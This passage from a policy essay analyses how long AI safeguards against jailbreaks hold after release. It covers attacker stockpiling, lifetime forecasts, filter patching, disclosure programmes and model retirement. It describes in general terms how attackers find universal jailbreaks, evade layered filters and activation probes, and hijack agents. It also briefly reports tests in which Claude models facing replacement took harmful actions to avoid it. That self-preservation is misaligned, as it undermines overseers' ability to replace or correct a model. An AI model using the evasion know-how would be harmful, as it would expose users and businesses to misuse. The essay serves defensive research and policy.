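or no delay if this is negative. For τ, the essay uses 4.3 months, the time in which the length of tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling, according to the research group METR. If the jailbreak's half-life is 12 months, the best delay is about 13 months. By then the jailbreak has only a 47% chance of still working, but it would be worth four times as much, so the expected value is 1.9 times that of using it immediately. Waiting makes sense whenever the half-life is longer than about three months.

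If attackers behave like this, a quiet first year is weak evidence that a model's safeguards are strong. The essay adds that some capable groups may not have started looking for jailbreaks, because current models are too weak to be worth the effort.

The best delay depends heavily on the half-life of jailbreaks, which nobody has measured. If jailbreaks lasted as long as the software flaws RAND studied, with a median of about five years, the best delay would be seven years. It also depends on how patient attackers are. If a criminal values money a year from now half as much as money today, the effect is the same as cutting the half-life from 12 months to six, and the best delay falls from 13 months to about four.

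The essay acknowledges that its result also depends on assuming that the attacker's gain rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of capability. If the gain doubled instead, it would be best to wait indefinitely when the half-life was longer than 4.3 months and not to wait at all when it was shorter. If the gain levelled off because models were already good enough for the attacker's purpose, there would be less reason to wait.

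For a frozen model, the most important assumption to check is that the target gets more capable, because a frozen model does not. Someone with a jailbreak that works only on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o gains nothing by saving it for a stronger model. An attacker who wants knowledge has reason to use it quickly, before an open-weight model offers the same help. An attacker who wants to take over an agent might gain by waiting, but only if the business is likely to give the agent access to more accounts or money.

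Saved jailbreaks can still threaten a frozen model indirectly. An attacker may hold back a jailbreak that works on a whole family of models until the next release. Once they use it and it becomes public, others can try it on the older versions too. An older version's safeguards could then fail suddenly, with no warning in its own record of attacks.

According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, though this is a judgment and not an observation. This possibility is a reason to treat measured break costs as upper limits and to assume a higher chance of a sudden break than the public record alone suggests, but it would be a mistake to add a fixed number of months to a forecast because of it.

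### How to state a lifetime

A full calculation combines the uncertainty in the trend with the chance of a sudden break. Suppose breaking the safeguards initially costs 8, 32 or 128 times the attacker's budget, this cost halves every three, six or twelve months, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The formula gives nine attainable lives, from 9 to 84 months, with a median of 30. The chance that the safeguards hold for t months is the share of these lives that are longer than t, multiplied by the chance that no sudden break has happened by then.

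| Yearly chance of a sudden break | 90% likely to last | 50% likely to last | 10% likely to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 30 months | 84 months |
| 20% | 6 months | 18 months | 43 months |
| 50% | 2 months | 10 months | 30 months |

At 50% a year, the range from two months to 30 is so wide that a single figure such as "ten months" would be misleading. But the calculation can still help with a decision, because the required life determines which part of the range matters. If a free substitute for the model's hacking help will be available in seven months, the safeguards have a 67% chance of holding for long enough at a 50% yearly chance of a sudden break, and an 88% chance at 20%. If they must protect an agent for 40 months, the figures are 3% and 16%. No plausible improvement in the estimates would make the second plan safe, so the business should limit what the agent can do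 or expect to replace the model. (An agent needs its own break cost and attacker budget, but the same ones serve here for comparison.)

A useful lifetime forecast includes a date, a probability, an attacker and a harm. For a version released on 1 January 2027, it might read: "We estimate a 67% to 88% chance that an attacker with $2,000 will be unable to find or copy a universal jailbreak for hacking requests before 1 August 2027." Without the attacker, a reader could not tell whether the forecast applies to an amateur or an intelligence service. The harm matters because the same model's safeguards can be far harder to break for biology requests than for hacking requests.

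The statement should also list its assumptions and the events that would require a new statement. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open-weight model. A newly published attack method or a change to the filters would be an equally good reason to retest. In the example, a forecaster who learned in March that jailbreaks had become eight times cheaper would subtract three halvings from each of the nine combinations and recalculate.

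A developer can check forecasts in this form. Of twenty forecasts made at 67%, about thirteen should come true. If only five do, the developer has probably underestimated the chance of sudden breaks or overestimated the cost-halving time. The dates of the failures may help to tell which. Failures spread evenly from the first month onwards would point to sudden breaks, while failures clustered near the end of the forecast period would suggest the break cost is falling faster than expected.

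## Patching the safeguards around an unchanged model

After release, a provider can make a model harder to break without changing its weights. The forecasts so far mostly leave this out and assume that a frozen model only gets easier to break. The provider can retrain filters on newly found jailbreaks, look for patterns across many requests, ban accounts and restrict who may use the model. How much longer these measures make the safeguards last depends mostly on how fast the provider learns of a jailbreak and blocks it, and on whether it keeps doing so for a version it has replaced.

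### What a provider can change

Besides retraining a filter, a provider can make it stricter. Anthropic sets Fable 5's cybersecurity filter to block many requests that are probably harmless but look a little like harmful ones. It calls these requests a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter then gets help only with requests in the margin, which are of little use to them. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, knowing that this would frustrate people doing legitimate work.

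Anthropic also analyses patterns of misuse after the model has responded. By then the user already has the answer, but the analysis may reveal that someone has sent hundreds of variations on one request, which a filter that checks one conversation at a time would miss. The provider can then ban the account and train the filter on those requests.

Restricting access reduces the number of people who can attack a model. Anthropic released the model behind Fable 5 in two forms. The public got Fable 5, with strong safeguards, while a few trusted partners got Mythos 5, with fewer. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that approved defenders can use it without its system-level cyber safeguards. OpenAI describes this tier of access more cautiously, as having safeguards "tailored to authorized defensive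 security work". A second tier offers models trained for security research.

Such programmes make it easier to keep the public filters strict, because professionals obstructed by those filters can work through approved accounts instead. Axios reported that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates. But anyone who takes over an approved account can also get around the public filters.

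### From a report to a repair

Anthropic patched Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 after Amazon's researchers got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. While the model was suspended under a US government order, Anthropic reviewed the researchers' evidence with Amazon and the government, then trained a classifier to block this behaviour. CAISI, the US government's testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The model returned 19 days after the order.

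When the new classifier catches a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the patch did little to stop anyone from getting that help. Anthropic considers the original jailbreak minor, reaching only into the safety margin.

Nobody could exploit the jailbreak during those 19 days, because nobody could use the model. A provider will usually keep a model in service while it works on a repair, and attackers can go on using the jailbreak until the repair is ready. Suppose that finding a universal jailbreak costs C, that each one works for D days before the provider blocks it, and that an attacker's project needs P days of access. If P is longer than D, the attacker has to find several, and the project costs about

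total cost = C × P/D

The novice in the earlier safety case needs 300 answers at ten a day, and therefore 30 days of access. If a jailbreak costs $2,000 and works for ten days, the novice needs three, for $6,000. If the provider blocks each one after five days, the novice needs six, for $12,000. Doubling the initial break cost to $4,000 would also raise the total to $12,000. Either change adds one cost-halving time (six months in the running example) to the attainable life.

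This only works for long projects. A novice who can send all 300 requests on the first day needs only one jailbreak, and a repair on day five comes too late. Limiting how many requests an account can send therefore makes fast repair more valuable. The formula also assumes that each new jailbreak takes as much effort as the last, but an attacker would learn from each one. D also includes the time it takes the provider to notice a jailbreak, so one that nobody reports or detects may last for the whole project, even if the provider could have blocked it quickly.

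Published repair times vary a good deal. OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI's report. CAISI's attack, which worked about half the time, combined a way of hijacking the agent with ordinary software bugs, which engineers know how to patch. After the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several updates to the safeguards. But The Decoder reported that the institute could not check the final result because the version it received had a configuration problem. Before starting a new forecast period after an announced repair, a forecaster should ask whether anyone outside the company has tested the repair.

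### Experiments on fast repair

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested whether a provider could block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing very few examples. They put a filter model in front of three language models, including GPT-4o, and attacked each combination with six published types of jailbreak. For each type, they gave another language model as few as one successful example and had it write 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then retrained the filter on the imitations and ordinary requests, leaving the three language models unchanged.

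Retraining with one example of each type of attack reduced the success rate of further attacks of that type by 99.6%, and of altered versions the filter had not seen by 93.6%. The imitations account for much of this reduction. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average after retraining without them, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Peng and colleagues also tried four other methods. One, in which a language model wrote text patterns for the filter to match, did almost as well against the original attacks but considerably worse against the altered ones.

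Retraining the filter hardly increased refusals of ordinary requests, perhaps partly because the researchers trained it on requests from the same collection they used to measure refusals.

A 93.6% reduction means an attacker needs roughly 15 times as many tries, but the break cost may rise by much less, because it is the price of the cheapest attack that works. Blocking one attack raises it only to the price of the next cheapest. With a six-month halving time, the repair adds three and a half months if the next attack costs 50% more, compared with almost two years if the break cost rises 15-fold. To gain close to two years, a provider has to block the alternatives too.

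The experiment also favoured the defence somewhat. Peng and colleagues assumed that the provider can recognize harmful answers after sending them, and they wrote the altered attacks themselves instead of letting attackers study the retrained filter. They warn that attackers who know how a provider responds may design attacks around it. They do not think rapid response is enough by itself where a single answer can cause serious harm.

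Later studies of Anthropic's filters give a better idea of how much such protection burdens a commercial product. The first version, which Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Further testing found two kinds of attack that hid harmful content from filters that checked requests and answers separately, so Anthropic redesigned the filters. The table shows how much computing each design that Cunningham and colleagues tested used, as a share of what the older one used, and the share of ordinary traffic it refused.

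| Filters | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter backed by a stronger one | 28% | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The first redesign made the filters more robust but increased their compute use by 50%. Later versions used less compute by running only a quick check on most traffic. In the production version, that check is a probe, a small calculation on the activations, which are the numbers the guarded model produces internally as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter model, and the system then combines the two scores. On one open-weight model, a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate filter takes about eight billion. If the older filters still added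 about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, the production version would add less than 1%.

The filters also made the jailbreaks that got through less useful, because having to disguise every question and answer weakens the model's performance. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack that evaded the older version of the filters, and to 49% under another. But Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce performance less.

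None of these studies measured how long a repair takes. Peng and colleagues counted how many examples a filter needs, and Cunningham and colleagues compared filter designs. The two studies of Anthropic's filters appeared a year apart, which suggests that a weakness in a filter's design takes much longer to fix than a gap in its training data.

### How outsiders report jailbreaks

A provider can learn of jailbreaks from its own monitoring or from people who report them, and some companies pay for reports. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that would get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the company's biology questions, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*. That is far more than the attacker with $2,000 could pay, so anyone with such a jailbreak to sell has a good reason to take it to OpenAI, though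 a second finder has less reason because only the first gets the full reward.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has fixed. It is also unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell all of them.

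Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing such an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But it pays nothing and covers only Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of the government's intervention in June, since its programme for weapons of mass destruction, where the danger is at least as great, remains closed.

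Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google says such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because a filter can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Companies may also have a legal motive for ignoring reports, because a record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them later.

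*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

In September 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre proposed adapting methods software companies use. Their work, which the institute announced as *From bugs to bypasses*, covers two kinds of programme. A "safeguard bypass bounty programme" rewards people for finding ways round safeguards, and a "safeguard bypass disclosure programme" gives people who have found one a way to report it. Professional Security reported that the suggested principles draw partly on the institute's experience of judging a large public red-teaming competition. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI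 Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies hoped bounties would help keep safeguards fit for purpose after deployment, the period a lifetime forecast covers.

The comparison with software is partly right. CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated software fixes since 1988, published a ChatGPT jailbreak as an ordinary vulnerability note and recorded that OpenAI had mitigated it. But one jailbreak can work on several companies' models, so *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, treats universal jailbreaks as a coordination problem rather than one vendor's bug. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse would notify every affected company at once and give them a limited time to respond before the finder could publish. Researchers at several US universities took a step in this direction in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

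A company that receives many reports must also decide which to deal with first. Anthropic's draft scale rates a cyber jailbreak from 0 to 4 by adding up scores for four things: how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it will start preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

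### Whether repairs reach older versions

The business that built its assistant on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o needs to know whether its provider's repairs also protect that version. There is little public evidence that repairs reach older versions, and some reason to doubt that they do. Anthropic's account of its June repair describes a new classifier for Fable 5 and does not mention adding it to older models. Anthropic's terms (see the first section) allow it to change the filters around a frozen model but do not require it to. People also cannot use the open programme to report a cyber jailbreak that works only on an older Claude model.

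Reusing safeguards on another model presents modest technical obstacles. A separate filter model reads text, so a provider can place it around almost any language model. Cunningham and colleagues compared filters on two different Claude models and did not think the difference between the models mattered much, because the filter largely determines how robust the whole system is. The probe, which saves more money than any other part of the system, cannot be reused this way. The one in the production version reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and would not work on those of another model, so the provider would have to train a new probe for each version.

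Providers may also have little incentive to patch the safeguards. By Anthropic's draft scale, most jailbreaks of the August 2024 GPT-4o would hardly need fixing, because free models have long matched that model. But the scale measures offensive hacking ability, so it leaves out the harm someone could do by hijacking the customer-service assistant.

Unless the provider says otherwise, a forecaster should assume that a legacy version's safeguards will get no further repairs, and calculate how long they will last only from the falling cost of breaking them. A business can ask which filters guard the version it uses and when the provider last updated them. It can also run its own filter and keep it updated regardless of what the provider does.

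### Where patching stops working

Providers usually make filters smaller than the models they guard, to save money and avoid delays. A smaller filter may fail to recognise a disguised request that the guarded model can still interpret. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a set of filters that no standard attack could get past on a collection of clearly harmful requests, but an attack designed for layered defences succeeded on 71% of those requests. It did so even though the researchers let the filters be strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless test requests, far more than would be acceptable in a commercial product.

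Probes might narrow this gap, because they use the larger model's own computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, a probe and a separate filter also tended to make different mistakes, so an attacker who fooled one would often fail against the other. But McKenzie and colleagues cite work by Bailey and colleagues (2025) in which attackers also evaded activation monitoring.

A more basic difficulty is that some attacks are methods for producing jailbreaks. The UK institute published an automated attack of this kind in February 2026, and blocking one jailbreak it has found does not stop someone from running the attack again. OpenAI seems to have met the same problem before it released GPT-5.6. According to the security vendor Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, OpenAI's documentation for the model records that the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in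 every round of testing, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks. Bans may work better than retraining against such methods, because an automated search has to send many suspicious requests before it succeeds.

Patches don't affect weights that people have already downloaded, because attackers can keep the old version after its developer publishes a safer one.

Repairs can make a model worse for ordinary users, as the June classifier did. A provider that responds to each new jailbreak by blocking a little more will gradually lose the customers who kept the old version because it was predictable. It can later reverse some of the extra blocking, as Anthropic did with its biology filter, but only if it keeps working on the filter.

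### Waiting for better filters

A developer that doubts its filters can hold back a new model instead of relying on repairs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that Anthropic, the company he runs, had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

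A filter that is good enough for an existing model may be too weak for a better one, which offers help that attackers cannot yet get elsewhere. Delaying the better model's release lets Anthropic launch it with safeguards that are harder to break. Those safeguards also don't have to hold as long if open-weight models catch up in the meantime. But Anthropic gives up revenue for as long as it waits.

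The pause applies to new models, so existing versions stay on sale with their current filters. Users of those versions will benefit from the work only if Anthropic also adds the improved classifiers to them.

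## When and why old model versions are withdrawn

A provider that has stopped repairing the filters around an old version can still protect people by withdrawing that version. The large providers routinely withdraw old versions, but the reasons they give have little to do with whether the safeguards still work.

### Four companies' schedules

The table compares the schedules that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google published in 2026 with the one in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The retirement date is when a provider stops serving a version.

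| Provider | Notice before retirement | Time from release to retirement | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews | 12 to 30 months for language models leaving between December 2026 and April 2027 | They fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | 12 to 25 months for versions since Claude 3, with a median of 14 | They fail |
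| Google's developer service | None to four weeks in recent cases | 8 weeks to 17 months in recent cases | A newer model answers them |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days, with the date set at launch | 18 months | A newer model answers them on most standard plans; otherwise they fail |

Actual notice can differ from the policy. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. OpenAI gives no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice. Anthropic gave users of Claude Opus 3 six months' notice in 2025, but it has given about 60 days for every retirement announced since December 2025.

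Google's developer service keeps model versions available for the shortest time. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, requests for Gemini 4 Argon will also be sent to another model from 15 December, nine weeks after its release. A business that chose one of these versions for its predictability will then get responses from a different model when it uses the old name.

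Withdrawal dates also depend on where a customer buys access. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and on 31 March 2026 it moved standard deployments of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. OpenAI itself will keep offering that version of GPT-4o until January 2027. Customers who have fine-tuned it on Microsoft's platform can use their fine-tuned models until 1 October 2027, almost 38 months after the date in the original model's name.

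Business customers sometimes keep access to a model for longer. OpenAI may sell a developer dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. In mid-November, Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as a supported model for business customers, five weeks after the developer service had started rerouting requests for it. In September, Google postponed the shutdown of an image model on that platform by more than five months. Microsoft, by contrast, tells customers that it makes no exceptions.

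These differences matter for a lifetime forecast because an attacker can use any available platform that still serves the version. The relevant end date is therefore the latest withdrawal date among the platforms open to that attacker.

### The reasons companies give

Anthropic retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". Each model needs its own share of computing hardware, and Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. According to *Deprecation notice*, a customer's post on OpenAI's forum, OpenAI told developers in 2026 that it was withdrawing a group of models to improve reliability and simplify the choice of model. Google cited capacity when it restricted its Gemini 2.5 models in September. Microsoft says it retires models as part of continually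 refreshing its catalogue.

None of the four companies gives weakened safeguards as a reason for its ordinary retirements. OpenAI and Anthropic say they retire old models as "safer and more capable" ones arrive, but a newer model can be safer even if the old one has not become easier to attack.

Two of the policies would allow a model to be retired for that reason. OpenAI can shorten its notice because of safety concerns, and Microsoft can retire a model on an emergency basis if it finds a compliance or security problem in it. Neither company defines how easy a jailbreak would have to become before it took such a step, so customers cannot tell whether a universal jailbreak costing $500 would lead to a patch, an early shutdown or nothing.

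### Service periods beside estimated lifetimes

The earlier calculation of how long safeguards hold combined nine possible rates of decline with a yearly chance of a sudden break. It also gives the chance that safeguards would outlast each of these service periods.

| Version | Time in service | Safeguards hold throughout, 20% yearly chance of a sudden break | Same, 50% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
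| Gemini 3.7 Flash, developer service | 8 weeks | 97% | 90% |
| Typical Claude version | 14 months | 69% | 40% |
| Microsoft's standard term | 18 months | About 50% | About 25% |
| August 2024 GPT-4o, from OpenAI | 29 months | 32% | 10% |
| The same version, fine-tuned at Microsoft | 38 months | 17% | 4% |

These numbers follow from the assumptions for a version whose break cost starts at 8 to 128 times the attacker's budget. They are not estimates for the named models, because nobody has measured the inputs for those models.

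Most retirements come too late to make much difference to attackers' access to hacking knowledge. Open-weight models catch up in roughly four to seven months, so a jailbreak is most useful to attackers in the first months after release, when companies don't normally withdraw a model. By month 14, attackers can get similar help from a model they run themselves.

Retirement matters more for agents, because an attacker can't use an open-weight model to reach a business's records. A customer-service assistant running on a 29-month-old model may have been easy to hijack for a year or more by the time the provider forces the business to switch models. Shortening the service period to 14 months would remove much of that exposure, although the replacement will have weaknesses of its own.

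### What the law requires after release

The European Union has the most relevant rules. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce those risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all signed, sets out a way to comply. Signatories must monitor a model after release and keep its safeguards robust throughout its life. They must also explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the risks acceptable, and update that explanation if something materially undermines it, as an easy-to-use universal jailbreak could. If the risks are no longer acceptable, the code's measures include restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

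The code also requires an update at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and uses have stayed the same. A frozen model may well qualify for this exception even though its attackers have improved, and the signatory would then have to notice that improvement itself.

The Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2024 version of GPT-4o almost seven months before that deadline, so these duties will probably never apply to that version as OpenAI serves it, even if it counts as a model with systemic risk.

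The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to setting a service life. It requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Most of the Act applies to products that reach the market on or after 11 December 2027. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, including in products already on sale. A model offered purely as an online service generally falls outside the Act. But a company that builds a hosted model into a device may have to support the device for five years, while the model's provider retires the model after 18 months. To meet its obligation, the company will need to be able to replace the model, much as organizations now try to make their encryption replaceable.

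California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an old one, so an unchanged version needs no further report. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, including those involving versions already in service. But the law defines such incidents mainly by actual harm or loss of control, so finding a jailbreak would not usually count.

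The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying advanced systems unless they take part in a government evaluation programme. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it. It centres on the decision to deploy and sets no schedule for retesting an unchanged model.

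None of these measures requires a company to withdraw a version after a set time or to retest it when attackers get better tools. A provider or regulator that wanted such a requirement could set an expiry date, require retesting after certain events, or restrict access as the version ages.

### A fixed expiry date

An expiry date is the simplest rule for withdrawing a model, and resembles NIST's schedule for phasing out weak encryption keys. Everyone knows in advance when to switch to another version, and the provider cannot delay the decision because a test result is ambiguous. Microsoft already sets a retirement date at launch, though for commercial reasons.

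Providers can find it hard to keep to a planned retirement date, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google retired each of the four Gemini 1.5 versions listed in its cloud documentation exactly a year after release. It planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2026, but a customer using the model in production pointed out on Google's forum that the newer models were still previews. Google later moved the cloud retirement date to 16 October, and kept the model available through its developer service until 1 December.

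An expiry date based on safeguards would also have to be much earlier than the current ones. Suppose a regulator wanted an 80% chance that the safeguards would hold until the version expired. Under the assumptions in the table above, the date would fall about nine months after release if the yearly chance of a sudden break is 20%, and about four months after release if it is 50%. Businesses would have to test and adopt a new model at least once a year. That effort would be wasted when a version's safeguards were unusually strong, and the expiry date would still come too late if someone broke them in the first week.

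### Retesting when a stronger attacker appears

Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting whenever a substantially stronger open-weight model appears, so tests are more frequent when attackers advance faster.

Fable 5 is an example of how the rule might work. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. GLM-5.2 came out the same month, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August, so retesting after each release would have meant three tests in about three months. If only a large jump in hacking ability triggered a retest, GLM-5.3 would have been the clearest case. Since hacking scores are a poor guide here, it would be better to have each leading open-weight model attack the frozen target in a short screening test, and to run a full test if the model does much better than earlier attackers.

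The provider also needs to decide what result would lead to retirement. Since customers need notice, it should announce the retirement while the safeguards still have at least that much time left. If n is the notice period, the announcement is due when the break cost falls to

C = B × 2^(n/h)

In the running example, the attacker's budget B is $2,000, and the break cost starts at $64,000 and halves every six months. A provider that promises six months' notice must announce the retirement when the cost reaches $4,000. With 60 days' notice, it can wait until the cost is about $2,500. If a retest after 12 months found a cost of $16,000, as expected, the version would have another 18 months before the cost fell to B, and the provider would not need to act yet. If the retest found a cost of $3,000, it would already be too late to give six months' notice, and the provider would have to patch the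 filters or restrict access until the version was retired.

The rule works less well for sudden breaks, because a new attack method, such as the UK institute's February 2026 method, can appear without a new model. Somebody also has to pay for the tests and report the results honestly. A provider with many customers on an old version has a reason to set a high threshold for "substantially stronger". An outside tester could reduce that problem if it still had access to the old version.

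### Narrowing access

A provider can also keep an old version available to existing users but close it to new ones. Microsoft does this 12 months after launch. From then until retirement at 18 months, only subscriptions that have already deployed that exact version can use it, and a new subscription does not get access just because another one in the same company has it. In September 2026, Google limited Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. Anthropic also used to close deprecated models to new customers, according to an August 2025 copy of its *Model Deprecations* page, but the current definition of "deprecated" does not include that restriction.

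These companies narrow access to manage capacity, but doing so could also make an attack more expensive. Suppose that finding a jailbreak takes $4,000 in queries and gets ten accounts banned. When anyone can open an account for almost nothing, the break cost is about $4,000. Once the version is closed to new users, the attacker has to buy or steal accounts that already have access. If each costs $400, the break cost rises to about $8,000. With a halving time of six months, that adds six months to the attainable life.

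Narrowing access to an old model version makes agents that still run on it harder to attack. While access is open, someone planning to hijack a customer-service assistant can open an account and rehearse on the same model version in private. After access narrows, they must experiment on the live assistant, where the business may notice. This helps only if every platform narrows access at about the same time, and it does not stop an attacker who opened an account early or already has a working jailbreak.

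Providers could continue to narrow access in stages. They might close a version to new customers after a year, then stop allowing it to act on accounts or spend money, and finally limit it to approved researchers. Providers can already manage lists of approved users. Google, for example, offers a version of Gemini 4 Neon with fewer cyber restrictions only to customers approved for defensive work.

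Of the three rules, narrowing access disrupts existing customers least, so a provider can apply it early even when the evidence is uncertain. It makes most sense as a default for ageing versions. The provider can then use retests to decide whether to retire a version fully before its expiry date, which applies even if nobody acts on the results.

### The case against early retirement

Withdrawals most immediately affect businesses. Anthropic tells customers to test their applications thoroughly on a replacement before the old model is retired. With 60 days' notice and a new retirement every year or so, a small company may spend much of its development time keeping an existing product working. When Google rerouted Gemini 2.5 Pro, customers also faced changes that could break their software, including new rules for how the model calls other programs. In another forum post, *Are Gemini discontinuation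 dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, a developer about to launch a product found that its model would be discontinued in two months.

A forced move to a new model can create a security problem. A business may have spent two years learning how its assistant responds to hostile messages and writing instructions to prevent failures. Those instructions may not work as well on the new model, and the business has the least opportunity to check when its requests are rerouted automatically.

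Anthropic acknowledges that when a model is retired, researchers also lose access to it for continuing and comparative studies. They can then no longer run repeated tests on one frozen version, which lifetime forecasts need most. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in its name. It was the model behind the best-performing filters that Cunningham and colleagues tested, and outsiders can no longer retest that combination. If other versions are also withdrawn after about a year, researchers will learn little about how safeguards fare in their second and third years.

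Some users become attached to a particular model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested that they relied on GPT-4o for conversation or creative work, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. LPCentre, a training company, writes that the episode led OpenAI to communicate better about later withdrawals. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with notice, but kept the dated versions available to developers. Anthropic, in its advice to people who miss an old model, accepts that the experience of using a specific model is "intrinsically important to many users".

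Anthropic has gone furthest in trying to reduce these downsides. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that it does so partly for safety, because in some tests Claude models that faced replacement, and had no other way to object, took harmful actions to avoid it. Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, to interview each model before retirement, and to write a report on the model's time in service. Claude Opus 3, which retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the whole process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

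Keeping a model's weights makes early retirement easier to defend, because the provider can reverse it. The provider could also let approved researchers continue their measurements after public access ends. But stored weights can be stolen, and a thief would have the model without its filters. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again. If a 2025 model returned in 2030, it would face the attackers of 2030, so the provider would first need to retest its safeguards and update its filters.

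The counterargument is that an old version stays dangerous for as long as someone serves it. A universal jailbreak will keep working on the frozen weights unless the filters around them stop it, and every month in service gives more people time to copy the jailbreak. This is a strong reason to quickly withdraw a version that gives help nobody can get elsewhere, as may be the case in biology, but a weak reason to withdraw a two-year-old general-purpose model whose knowledge attackers can already get for free.

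For agents, the argument for withdrawing an old version depends on what each business has connected to the model, which the provider often does not know. The provider could publish the results of its retests so that businesses with sensitive agents can switch to a newer version early and the others can wait. Withdrawing the old version from everyone at once would force many customers to switch even though they would gain little protection.

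### Why open-weight models cannot be retired

Nobody can retire an open-weight model. Its developer can remove the download page and stop offering the model on its own servers, but people who have the files can keep running them and pass them on. According to UK AISI, the option to withdraw such a model is permanently lost. If a cloud company stops hosting an open-weight model, a customer can move the same weights to another host.

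For many customers, it is an advantage that an open-weight model can't be withdrawn. UK AISI also points out that such a model gives its users a dependable base that no provider can change or deprecate. A business tired of switching models every 14 months might reasonably adopt one. Researchers can repeat an experiment on it years later, and users who like how it responds can keep using it.

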